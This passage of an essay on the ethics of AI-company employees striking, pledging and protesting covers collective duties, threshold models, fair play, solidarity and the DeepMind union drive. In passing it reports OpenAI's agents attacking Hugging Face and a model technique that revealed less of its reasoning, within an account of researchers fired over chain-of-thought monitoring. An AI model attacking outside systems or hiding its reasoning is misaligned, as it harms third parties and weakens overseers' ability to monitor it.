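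Stephanie Collins accepts this objection in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013). She argues that the individuals have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can decide, and that the group, once it exists, has the duty to act. As Kahn summarises her view, this applies where people could help by organising and no existing group could provide that help. Kahn's own account concerns people who contribute to a harm that builds up from many separate acts, and who have to organise because they will otherwise go on producing it. On either view, employees without a union would begin with modest steps, such as finding out who else is worried and agreeing on how to decide.

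In *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), Anne Schwenkenbecher argues that several people can hold a duty jointly if they are able to act together and have reason to ask what "we" should do. If four strangers could lift a car off an injured cyclist, they can have a duty to lift it without first forming an organisation. But the strangers can all see the cyclist and each other, whereas employees may disagree about whether there is an emergency and may not know who else would help. Kagan raises a more general doubt about whether each member of a group inherits its duty, and asks what a member should do if that duty conflicts with one of their own. An engineer who supports her parents, for example, could face such a conflict.

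Suppose Ana and Ben can each keep a dangerous training run going alone, so it will stop only if both walk out. Both stay. Ana couldn't have stopped the run by leaving, because Ben would have continued it, and the same is true of Ben. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, neither has done anything wrong. Felix Pinkert argued in 2015 that people in such cases must also be ready to cooperate if others are. On this view, Ana is at fault if she would have stayed even if Ben had been willing to leave. If she was prepared to leave with him and he wasn't, only Ben is at fault.

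### If others will not act

A duty to join a strike may lapse if hardly anyone else will join. Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, argues that people have to contribute only when success is likely enough, and that how likely it must be depends on what is at stake. He compares two searches of a shopping mall, one for a lost teddy bear and one for a lost child. After an hour, the chance of success is equally small in both. The searchers may give up on the bear, but it would be outrageous to give up on the child.

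On this view, an employee who fears a catastrophe can drop out of a strike only if she believes its chances are very poor. Believing that it will probably fail isn't enough. Even then, Hindriks thinks people may have a duty to persuade others when too few are willing. She could tell colleagues that she would stop work if enough of them did, and ask how many others would have to join before they would. If she has asked everyone she safely can and found no support, she has no duty to lose her job by striking alone when it won't achieve anything. She may still have to refuse particular tasks to avoid complicity.

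Anyone can claim to be ready to join a strike that nobody has called. The claim means more if it includes a number and colleagues can hold the person to it.

### A chain of ten engineers

In Timur Kuran's account of hidden opposition, one slightly braver person can set off a chain of others joining. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) helps explain why losing one person can also break the chain. Granovetter used "threshold" for the number of others a person waits for before joining, but "joining point" avoids confusion with the number of participants an action needs to succeed.

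Suppose ten engineers have joining points of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first stops work alone, the second follows because one person has stopped, the third because two have, and eventually all ten are on strike. If the company had moved the engineer with a joining point of 3 to another office the week before, the first three would still have stopped. But the next engineer needs four others and would have seen only three, so the strike would have ended with three people instead of ten.

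If the company had moved the engineer with a joining point of 9 instead, nine people would still have gone on strike. On average, removing one of the ten at random shrinks the strike by 5.5 people, including the one removed. The earlier expected-value calculation assumed that a joiner adds only herself, so it could greatly underestimate the effect of someone whose colleagues are waiting for her to join. That assumption never overestimates a joiner's effect, but an employee seldom knows whether anyone is waiting for her.

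A manager who saw only three strikers wouldn't know that six more had been willing to join. But the engineers in Granovetter's model respond only to how many others have joined. Real employees also care about who has joined and why, and they don't always become more willing as the numbers grow.

### The Hong Kong experiment

Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested how people respond to learning how many others plan to protest. Each year on 1 July, supporters of democracy in Hong Kong marched against the Chinese Communist Party's rule. A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to go, and paid them for correctly guessing what percentage of the other students in the study planned to. The day before the march, they told a randomly chosen two-thirds of the students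 the true figure, 17%. Two weeks after the march, they asked the students whether they had gone. A total of 1,234 students completed all three surveys.

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more people were planning to go than they had guessed, and more likely when they learned that fewer were. If people are more willing to march when others do, the opposite should have happened.

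| Earlier guess | Marched, if not told the true figure | Marched, if told |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 3.5% (10 of 288) | 1.4% (8 of 585) |
| Too high | 0.9% (1 of 113) | 7.3% (18 of 248) |

Only 37 of the students marched, so a few different decisions would have changed these percentages a lot. The fall of 2.1 percentage points in the top row is significant only at the 10% level. The rise of 6.4 points in the bottom row is much stronger evidence, as is the result for both groups combined. *Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021) found the same pattern among 1,510 people in Germany's four largest cities before a climate protest. When someone's estimate of others' participation rose by one percentage point, their own probability of taking part fell by 0.67 points.

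Cantoni and colleagues suggest three explanations. Some students may have left the marching to others once they thought enough people would go (free riding). Students also expected a violent crackdown to be more likely at a larger march. And marching in a small crowd shows more commitment, which may have appealed to students whose friends strongly opposed the government. The researchers expect these effects mainly in long-running movements that the authorities partly tolerate. In a single confrontation that will either succeed or be crushed, they think people are more likely to join because others have.

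A strike at an AI company is probably closer to the single confrontation, since a manager can dismiss three strikers far more easily than 300. But an open letter at a company that receives several a year is somewhat like an annual march, and an employee who hears that 900 colleagues have signed may conclude that she isn't needed. Organisers who want more people might do better to say that they have 260 of the 300 they need, but they have to give the true figure. Someone who hides the fact that the strike already has 400 people, so that others will feel needed, is tricking them into taking a risk.

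### "We Will Not Be Divided"

While Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided". According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, they asked the leaders of both companies to stand together and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

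Reece (2026), in *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*, quotes the letter's claim that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," the signers wrote. If Google's executives expect OpenAI to accept the terms, refusing loses them the contract without preventing anything, but they have less to lose and may succeed if they are confident that OpenAI will refuse too. Each signature was supposed to make staff at the other company more confident, much as one engineer walking out encourages the next in Granovetter's model.

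The letter gained signers quickly. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* counted 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put the total at more than 200 on 27 February. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* gives 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI for the following day. The total later approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

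The companies did not act together, because both OpenAI and Google later made their own deals with the Pentagon. Sam Altman could argue that OpenAI hadn't given in, since The Decoder reports that he had told staff its contract would include the same safety limits Anthropic wanted. According to WrittenlyHub, at least two OpenAI researchers still publicly criticised the deal.

The letter's reasoning was sound but incomplete. It reassured staff by showing them where their colleagues stood, but executives made the decisions, and signing didn't commit anyone to stop work if the executives gave in. The roughly 1,000 signers made up well under 1% of Google's workforce and a minority of OpenAI's. Nothing visible changed as the total rose from 225 to almost 1,000, which suggests that the last few hundred names were far from any tipping point. Later signers may have had some effect that outsiders can't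 see, such as on the wording of OpenAI's contract, but they can hardly be credited with Altman's message about safety limits, which came when the letter was still small.

### A promise to stop if others do

A proposal published in May 2026 tried to address both weaknesses by asking the people who do the work to commit to stopping it. They would make a *conditional pledge*, a promise that binds only if enough others make it too. Researchers would promise to stop improving AI models' capabilities for at least *K* months if *N* researchers at each leading company promised the same. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. Researchers would first answer a survey about what terms they might accept. The suggested companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and a website would show how many people had signed at each, without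 naming the company.

A conditional pledge removes much of the problem this section began with. Nobody stops work until the number is reached, so nobody loses pay in a strike that was bound to be too small. The pledge also lets Ana and Ben show that they are ready to cooperate. Because every company has to reach *N*, researchers at one company needn't worry that they are handing the lead to another.

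That last condition makes the pledge hard to trigger. If each of the seven companies independently had a 70% chance of reaching *N*, the chance that all seven would reach it would be about 8%. With three companies the chance would be 34%, but the other four could carry on. One critic estimated that the less trustworthy laboratories were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need researchers at xAI to take part. Researchers in China might face government scrutiny as well as dismissal. The same critic thought progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve less than its supporters hope. The proposer accepted that researchers' influence might be shrinking, but thought the companies still needed them.

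The proposal also faces practical objections. The website would have to check that signers worked where they claimed, and the proposer knew of no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Researchers in the United States on H-1B visas who lose their jobs have 60 days to find a new sponsor. An agreement among employees of rival companies might also raise antitrust questions.

The proposer argued that even a pledge that never took effect would be useful. A high count would show the public that researchers were willing to make a sacrifice, and a low one would show that governments can't leave the industry to regulate itself. A company could instead take a low count as a sign that its staff don't want a pause. Neither conclusion about a low count is reliable if people didn't join because they feared being identified.

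A stronger objection from employers is that a pledge commits people to stop work at an unknown future date, even if the company has by then fixed the problem or is fixing it. An expiry date would help, as would a right to withdraw before the pledge takes effect. But if withdrawing is too easy, the number of signers is a poor guide to how many will stop work. If a halt needs 70 people at a company and three in ten signers are likely to back out, the threshold *N* has to be at least 100.

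Because a halt is unlikely, an engineer may also be tempted to sign just to look brave, expecting that the required number of signatures will never be reached. If it is reached, colleagues will give up their pay, and perhaps their visas, partly because they counted on her. Before signing, she should ask herself whether she would stop work if hers were the last name needed and the halt began on Monday.

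## Fairness, solidarity and the freedom to stay out

An engineer who hasn't signed a pledge hasn't promised anyone anything. But suppose her colleagues strike without her, lose a month's pay and win. They may tell her that she should have joined because she now benefits from their sacrifice. Their complaint is about fairness, so it doesn't depend on whether her joining would have made a difference.

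### Fair play and benefits nobody asked for

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set out the idea behind this complaint in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). He argued that when people restrict their freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. If a village agrees not to water gardens during a drought, a villager who waters hers at night wrongs the neighbours who kept to the agreement. In 1964 John Rawls called this the duty of fair play. He held that it applies only if the scheme is just, its benefits depend on nearly everyone's cooperation, and the person has accepted them.

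The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes schemes in which people contribute resources from schemes in which they refrain from something harmful, such as polluting. A research strike meant to slow AI down is of the second kind. A colleague who goes on improving models benefits from whatever safety the strikers achieve and also keeps her salary.

Robert Nozick attacked the principle of fairness in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and post a list giving each adult a day to run it. You sometimes open your window and enjoy the music, and after 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thought you had no duty to give up the day, just as someone who throws a book into your house can't demand payment for it. The engineer can likewise say that she never asked anyone to strike for her.

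Cullity (1995), in *Moral free riding*, agrees that some unrequested benefits create no debt. If elves mend your shoes overnight and leave a bill, you needn't pay. He thinks this is because nearly everyone would be worse off if people could charge for favours nobody had ordered, not because you didn't order the repair. Some schemes avoid this problem. On his view, staying out of a scheme is unfair if a person gains more from it than she gives up, if demands of that kind would not leave nearly everyone worse off, and if she has no legitimate moral objection to it. A free rider in this position claims a privilege that she wouldn't allow everyone else.

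### Safety as a shared good

People can't decline the benefits of safer AI. If an obligation requires accepting a benefit, as Rawls thought, it is hard to see how safety could ever create one. George Klosko argued in 1992 that acceptance isn't necessary when a good is indispensable to anyone's life, as national defence is. A strike that prevented a catastrophe would provide such a good.

Fair play gives strikers a weak claim on their colleagues. A strike still under way hasn't yet provided anything, and an engineer who thinks it will hand the lead to a less careful company doesn't believe she is getting a benefit. If safety did create a debt, a baker in Lagos would owe the strikers as much as she does. Unlike the baker, she can help to stop the danger and may be adding to it. Those are reasons to act, but they come from the duty to prevent harm and from complicity rather than from fair play.

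The principle applies more naturally to benefits for the staff themselves. A Meta employee who agreed with the petition against data collection but didn't sign it accepts a benefit in exactly Rawls's sense when she uses the pause the company later allowed. Signing would have been a small sacrifice, so perhaps she owes the signers no more than a fair hearing and a signature next time. Sofia Liguori's colleagues at Google DeepMind gained from her decision to publish the laboratory's contract, but she acted alone, so they owe her gratitude rather than a contribution to a joint scheme.

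Employees can also bear a fair share of a strike's cost without striking. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees strike and each loses $20,000, a total of $6 million. If all 1,000 wanted the strike to succeed and split the cost equally, each would bear $6,000. An engineer who can't risk her visa could pay that amount into a strike fund. If the other 699 abstainers did the same, each striker would get back $14,000.

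### Two accounts of solidarity

Strikers appeal to solidarity more often than to fair play. In *A Moral Theory of Solidarity* (2016), the philosopher Avery Kolers argues that solidarity means deferring to a group that suffers injustice, even against one's own judgement about what to do. *Avery Kolers, A Moral Theory of Solidarity*, a review of the book, gives his definition of deference as "political action on others' terms". A supporter who boycotts only the firms she would have chosen herself is still deciding for herself. Kolers thinks this repeats the inequality, because comfortable people are already used to deciding which complaints count. One difficulty with deference is that members of wronged groups seldom all agree, so the supporter has to use her own judgement about whom to follow.

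Andrea Sangiovanni argues in *Solidarity as Joint Action* (2015) that solidarity is a way of acting together. The participants share the goal of overcoming some serious adversity. Each intends to do a part and is committed to seeing it through, none overrides the others' will, and all are ready to share one another's fate in matters that bear on the goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solidarity in Social and Political Philosophy*, he thinks one-sided support is hard to tell apart from charity or backing a good cause. Kolers disagrees in "Solidarity is not joint action", his reply to a later essay by Sangiovanni.

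Neither account easily supports a duty for a well-paid researcher to strike on the public's behalf. Following a colleague on a seven-figure salary who calls the strike isn't deference in Kolers's sense, because she isn't the wronged group. The public hasn't asked for a strike either. Almost two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too quickly, according to a poll cited in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, but holding that opinion isn't the same as choosing a strike over a law or a letter. Kolers's view would apply more directly if the low-paid contractors who label training data struck over their own conditions and asked researchers not to send the work elsewhere.

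Sangiovanni's account fits researchers better, but mostly after they have joined. It explains what strikers owe one another and gives an outsider no duty to join them. It is also demanding, because it requires strikers to share one another's fate. A researcher with millions in shares and a new hire on a visa don't do that just by striking together. They come closer if the researcher promises to cover the new hire's rent and legal fees if the new hire is dismissed.

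### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had campaigned to keep a model's *chain of thought* readable. This is the reasoning a model writes out as it works towards an answer, and people can use it to monitor what the model is doing. Korbak had also been the main technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

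The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source. It suspected that secrets had reached Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher then at the non-profit Redwood Research. METR had hired him to help with the Hugging Face logs. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later managers called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

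Neither side disputes this outline. The table shows where they differ. It also draws on *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent to OpenAI's safety committees, and on the company's public reply, which The Indian Express (2026) prints in full.

| Point in dispute | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with outsiders | Talking to METR was Korbak's job. Balesni had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed secrets from what he shared. None of the three ever passed on confidential information | All three broke clear policies on sensitive information |
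| Signal | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
| An executive's email | Wang had access for recruiting and asked IT to remove it. She opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not the problem |
| Why they lost their jobs | They had put safety before the company's short-term interests | A "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what their letter described, and had nothing to do with raising concerns |

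OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI has not said publicly what they did.

Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, considers the reasons given to the three researchers weak and probably pretexts, partly because each researcher heard a different one. But an inquiry into a single leak could well turn up a different breach by each person, so the differing reasons are weaker evidence of a pretext than they seem. OpenAI's fear of its own insiders was also reasonable. The Indian Express reports in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* that on 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with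 hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. His arrest isn't evidence against the three researchers, but it shows why a company might take secret messages seriously.

The company's silence is harder to defend. Zvi accepts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that an employer with good reasons may have legal, ethical and practical grounds for not publishing them. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. But that privacy chiefly protects the employees, and Balesni has invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reasons verbally, with no details of what he had said or when. The three also heard a rumour about a board-level memo that, according to their letter, OpenAI had never raised with them, so they could not answer any accusation in it.

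The three dismissed employees had feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to end its work with METR. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, but Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three employees saw the terms as a retreat from Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. The agreements don't settle OpenAI's motives for the dismissals, because it might have signed them whether it fired the three for misconduct or for their views.

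### What an undecided colleague can ask for

Wang wrote that she feared the three would not be the last unless employees "take a stand now against this kind of maneuver". She didn't say what kind of stand. Zvi noted that current OpenAI employees had not commented on the dismissals. Some may have believed the company, and Korbak said others had told him they were afraid.

An engineer at OpenAI may ask around and still be unable to tell who is right. Fair play doesn't help her much, because even if she was one of the 394 OpenAI employees who signed July's letter calling for a slowdown, signing it didn't commit her to defend every other signer. Kolers's account doesn't help either, because on that account she should defer to the wronged party, and she can't tell whether OpenAI wronged the three.

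She can still ask for a fair procedure. The company would give the three researchers its charges in writing and let them reply, and someone outside the chain of management that dismissed them would review the evidence confidentially. The reviewer would tell staff the result if the three agreed. She could sign such a request without accusing the managers of lying or the researchers of misconduct.

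The twenty House Democrats who wrote to Altman on 29 October did something close to this, but went further. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. They also called the three "apparent whistleblowers". The undecided engineer could ask the same questions without calling the three whistleblowers. She could also repeat the researchers' request for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. It would be awkward for OpenAI to resent that request, since the company has said it "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

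Managers could object that a review would teach the next leaker how the company traces leaks. That concern justifies restricting what the reviewer publishes, but it is a poor reason to refuse a review. Managers could also say that a petition with a hundred names is a vote of no confidence, whatever its wording, and some would probably see it that way. But a proper review would help the company if the company's charges are sound.

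Supporters of the three might complain that asking for a procedure is a comfortable way to avoid taking sides, and they would be right if she kept asking after the facts had become clear. If OpenAI refuses any review, she will know that she too could lose her job without a chance to answer the charges, and she can protest about that without knowing whether the three are innocent.

### Reasons to stay out

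An employee who disagrees with a protest needs no excuse for staying out. If she thinks that a strike would make AI more dangerous, or that the military contract is a good one, she has no reason to join and isn't free riding. But her objection has to be sincere. Someone who privately hopes the strikers win, and finds objections to their demand only when they ask her to join, is free riding.

Other reasons don't weaken the case for the protest, but they make joining too great a sacrifice for a particular person. Parents still have a duty to support their children when their colleagues are protesting for a good cause, although this is a weaker reason to stay out for a researcher with several years' salary saved than for an engineer with a mortgage and no savings. A worker on a visa who loses their job may have to leave the country within weeks. Junior staff have less money saved, fewer contacts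 who might hire them, and usually less influence over the decision they would be protesting. Senior people are therefore in a poor position to criticize them for staying out, especially if they haven't joined yet themselves.

Google's 2024 dismissals over Project Nimbus, its contract with the Israeli government, show how hard it can be for people who join a protest to judge the personal consequences in advance. On 16 April, employees occupied offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more the following week, for a total of about 50, at least 40 of whom had not been arrested. Google reasonably argued that colleagues should be able to work without a sit-in around them. But if many of the 50 had taken no part, as critics say and Google denies, then employees who had chosen to take no risk lost their jobs along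 with the people who planned the protest.

An employee with a lot to lose therefore can't make herself safe by taking a small part, and may reasonably stay away from the building that day. Organisers should tell her this before she decides.

An excuse covers only acts that are hard or risky enough to need one. A worker whose visa depends on her job can be excused from striking, but not from correcting a rumour about a striker if she can do that safely. Colleagues should not demand proof of an excuse, because an honest answer might reveal an illness, a debt or an insecure immigration status.

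### What joiners and abstainers owe each other

An employee who stays out of a strike can carry on with her own job, but in most cases she shouldn't take over a striker's. If 300 people stop work and 50 of their colleagues each cover for one of them, the company loses the work of only 250. Each of those 50 has cancelled a striker's sacrifice, which goes beyond declining to help. If a manager tells her to cover, she can reply that her own work fills the day. If she would lose her job by refusing, she can cover for the same reason she stayed out of the strike, but she doesn't have to volunteer for more than the manager requires. Work that protects people from immediate danger, such as monitoring a model that is already running, is an exception.

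Someone who thinks the strike is seriously harmful may believe she ought to keep the struck project going. If so, she should tell the strikers openly. Disagreeing with them doesn't entitle her to pass organisers' names to managers who may retaliate, or to repeat accusations she hasn't checked.

Joiners may argue with colleagues who stay out, and may criticise those who have no good reason for doing so. They may not threaten a colleague's career, circulate a list of people who haven't signed, or shun people until they sign. Such pressure wrongs the people subjected to it and misleads anyone who treats the number of signatures as a measure of support, as may have happened with OpenAI's letter in 2023. Asking a colleague privately why they haven't joined is fairer than reproaching them in public, because the person asking may not know what the colleague has to lose.

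If the strikers win a right to refuse military projects, it should belong to every employee, including those who opposed the strike. If they lose and the company dismisses some of them, colleagues who wanted them to win but couldn't afford to join can still share the burden by giving money, writing honest references, or introducing them to someone who is hiring.

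## Joining a strike or a refusal to work

Strikers stop doing the work they agreed to do in their contracts, but they expect to keep their jobs. An engineer at an AI company needs a reason to think this is permissible for her, but philosophers who defend strikes have mostly had much poorer workers in mind.

### What justifies withholding labour

The political theorist Alex Gourevitch defends the right to strike as a right to resist oppression. Tribune's *The Only Effective Strike Is a Disruptive Strike* (2023) explains his argument that most people own too little to live on, so they have to work for somebody and obey managers. The managers' powers come partly from the law, partly from clauses the workers signed, and partly from the workers' fear of losing their income. Gourevitch thinks property and contract law help sustain this oppression, so strikers are sometimes justified in breaking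 those laws, for instance by occupying a workplace to keep replacements out.

Employers often object that strikers are breaking an agreement. The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, gives the common reply that employers usually have more money and better legal advice than the people they hire, so an agreement between them is fair only if workers can bargain together and stop work. Borman (2017), in *Contractualism and the Right to Strike*, bases the right on self-determination in economic life and concludes that a strike is presumptively legitimate whatever the merits of its demands. An outsider who thinks a demand is foolish can therefore still accept that workers may strike for it, unless there are weightier reasons against the strike.

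A worker can justify conscientious refusal without being poor or acting with many others. A doctor who won't assist at an execution is declining to do something she believes is wrong, and an engineer who won't build a targeting tool can give the same reason. But this reason only justifies refusing the work she believes is wrong, which is much less than a strike. If the engineer stops improving a translation feature until the company drops the targeting tool, she is withholding work she doesn't object to in order to put pressure on the company, and that needs a separate justification.

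### Strikers who could afford to leave

A researcher with several million dollars in shares and offers from three rival companies isn't forced to work for anybody. She still takes orders, and Google DeepMind's lifelong non-disparagement clause is an example of a power that workers sign over to managers. Yet it is hard to call her oppressed when she could retire tomorrow. Gourevitch's argument applies better to a colleague on a visa, and better still to the contractors who label training data.

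The researcher also has less to justify than the strikers Gourevitch defends. Their pickets and occupations interfere with other people's liberties, and he defends these tactics on the grounds that workers who are easily replaced may have no other way to win. Workers who are hard to replace can often win by staying at home. In the 2016 strike at the American telecoms company Verizon, the replacements still couldn't do the job properly after seven weeks, and the company gave way on important demands.

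Unequal bargaining power is also a weak argument for people whose employers compete to hire them, at least on pay. It is stronger where the purpose of the work has changed. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED, quotes a DeepMind employee recalling that when they joined, "we really made a big deal about the principles, the red lines". Google has since dropped its pledge on weapons. Even with an excellent lawyer, an employee couldn't have bargained over a secret contract that Google would sign years later. The company can answer that a published principle was never a term of anyone's employment and that staff who dislike the change can leave.

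Borman's argument applies even when the strikers are wealthy, since rich people also have an interest in deciding how they work. So does the argument in *The Right to Strike and Contestatory Citizenship*, which bases the right to strike on freedom from forced labour, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Both arguments are harder to apply when the strikers act for other people. Self-determination explains why engineers should have a say in what they build, but it doesn't so easily explain why they should have a say in how Israel or the United States fights a war.

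The Evatt Foundation's *The case for re-evaluation* considers strikes over an employer's trading partners, in which workers act on ethical beliefs rather than in their own interest. It suggests that a broad view of workers' interests, or an appeal to free speech, might justify protecting these strikes. Free speech is a good defence of a one-day protest but a weaker one of a stoppage that lasts until the company gives in, because those strikers rely more on the company's losses than on what they say.

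The legal scholar Sheldon Leader argues that strikes intrude on other people's freedom and so need appropriate reasons. Borman objects that the strike is then justified entirely by those reasons and not by freedom of association. That seems right for strikes on behalf of third parties. Employees who struck to make their company sell surveillance tools to a dictator would also be exercising self-determination, but few people would think that justified the strike. An engineer who joins a strike over her own hours can rely largely on her right to strike, but if the strike is about a war or a dangerous model, she also has to be able to defend the demand.

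### Who elected the engineers?

Employees can make a good demand without having the authority to impose it. Nobody elected the employees of AI companies to set policy on weapons or the speed of research. Fortune (2026) reports that Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms manufacturer Anduril, cited Google's withdrawal from Project Maven when he warned of a world in which Silicon Valley executives had "more foreign policy power than the president". Similarly, Sam Altman wrote that he was terrified by the prospect of AI companies behaving as if they outranked the government, according to Semafor.

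Strikers can reply that nobody elected the executives either. Altman accepts this, saying in TechRadar's *‘Find a way to work together’* that people appointed through a democratic process should make the most important decisions about national security, "not me, and not the CEO of some other lab". The reply works well against an executive who tells staff to leave such questions to management, but not against the government, because voters chose the president whose officials wanted to buy the software. It also doesn't give the strikers a mandate. Company law at least lets executives decide what the company sells, under a board that can dismiss them, and gives ordinary employees no such role.

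The democratic objection has limits too. An elected government may buy from a willing supplier or ask the legislature for a law compelling an unwilling one, but nobody owes it their labour until such a law exists. The objection becomes more serious as strikers gain power. The Pentagon can go elsewhere if one laboratory's staff refuse, but if the staff of every capable laboratory refuse, they have in effect decided a question of defence policy for everyone. Strikers with that much power have a reason to make demands that return the decision to the public, such as publication of a contract's terms or a delay while legislators consider it.

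The objection applies less to a research strike over safety. No legislature decided how fast AI should advance, so strikers who delay a training run override executives rather than voters. They still affect people who had no say, including anyone who would have benefited from the model sooner.

### The Google DeepMind union drive

Strikers who claim to speak for the staff need some evidence that the staff agree. Organisers at Google DeepMind in London have been seeking it through a formal ballot. Bot Mutiny reports that their campaign began in February 2025, when Google's parent company dropped the weapons pledge. In April 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted on whether to seek recognition, which would entitle their unions to bargain on behalf of the staff. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* says that Google's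 approaching deal with the Pentagon prompted the vote. The workers cited the war with Iran and the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic as signs that the Pentagon was "not a responsible partner".

The result was 98% in favour, but only union members voted, so it shows little about what everyone else thought. DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize" at that stage.

In May the CWU gave Google ten working days to recognise it and a second union, Unite. According to Computer Weekly, the workers demanded that Google stop Israel and the US military from using its AI, restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

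An individual right to refuse would protect an engineer's conscience but wouldn't stop any contract, since Google could give the work to a willing colleague. It would also be difficult to apply to a general model. Someone assigned to drone software can decline it, but a researcher who makes Gemini better at reasoning improves its civilian and military uses together, so she must either accept the military use or stop improving the model. Google could fairly say that it can't run a laboratory whose staff may decline to work on its main product.

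Some staff have considered stopping such improvements together, in a research strike. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), a DeepMind software developer said managers had ignored two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, and answered questions at staff meetings with lines from the communications team. The developer said workers would now raise their concerns through the union, and if managers ignored those too, "we would discuss doing a research strike". Colleagues were therefore being asked to support a union and, at most, to discuss a strike later.

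On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body. Its spokesperson described the unions' request as one to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks disappointed the organisers. John Chadfield, the CWU's officer for technology workers, said management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as a "box-ticking exercise".

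Google did open its British offices to recruiters from another union, Prospect, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, as Stan (2026) reported on 2 November in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*. Ten days later the CWU and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot that would bind the company. About 1,000 employees would be covered. A DeepMind spokesperson, Tom Hewett, said that the company had listened to staff who wanted a union and to those who opposed one, and had "acted in good faith from the outset".

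The ballot had not taken place by 1 December, according to Steinhorn, and there was no result by 5 December. Staff told her that DeepMind had first argued that unions were undemocratic, a weak objection because the staff were asking for a vote. It now says a union could negotiate over matters such as holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts or technologies people work on. If that position holds, the organisers could win the ballot and still be unable to make Google discuss the contracts that led many of them to join.

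DeepMind's organisers could also lose the vote. They hope that more than half of the 1,200 people in the London office will vote and that most of those will vote yes. Rockstar, the company that makes the *Grand Theft Auto* games, held a recognition ballot of more than 1,544 British staff in November. Pooran reports in *GTA developer Rockstar’s UK staff vote against union recognition deal* that turnout was 93.2% and that 75.3% voted against the union. Rockstar's employees had different grievances, so the result doesn't predict DeepMind's, but it does show how much the views of active union members can differ from those of the rest of a workforce.

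Two of them told Steinhorn that they took some inspiration from a "faceless" student movement in Serbia, which had no single leader. The lack of a single leader makes it harder for a company to retaliate against the people in charge, but also harder for a prospective joiner to find out who sets the demands and hold them to their promises. Before voting yes, she can at least ask how the union would decide on a strike and whether she could vote against one.

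### Whether a strike must be the last resort

Many people think workers should strike only after milder methods have failed. A dispute at OpenAI in 2026 suggests that milder methods sometimes work. It concerned Leading the Future, a political committee that spends on American elections to influence AI policy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given the committee $25 million and planned to give $25 million more.

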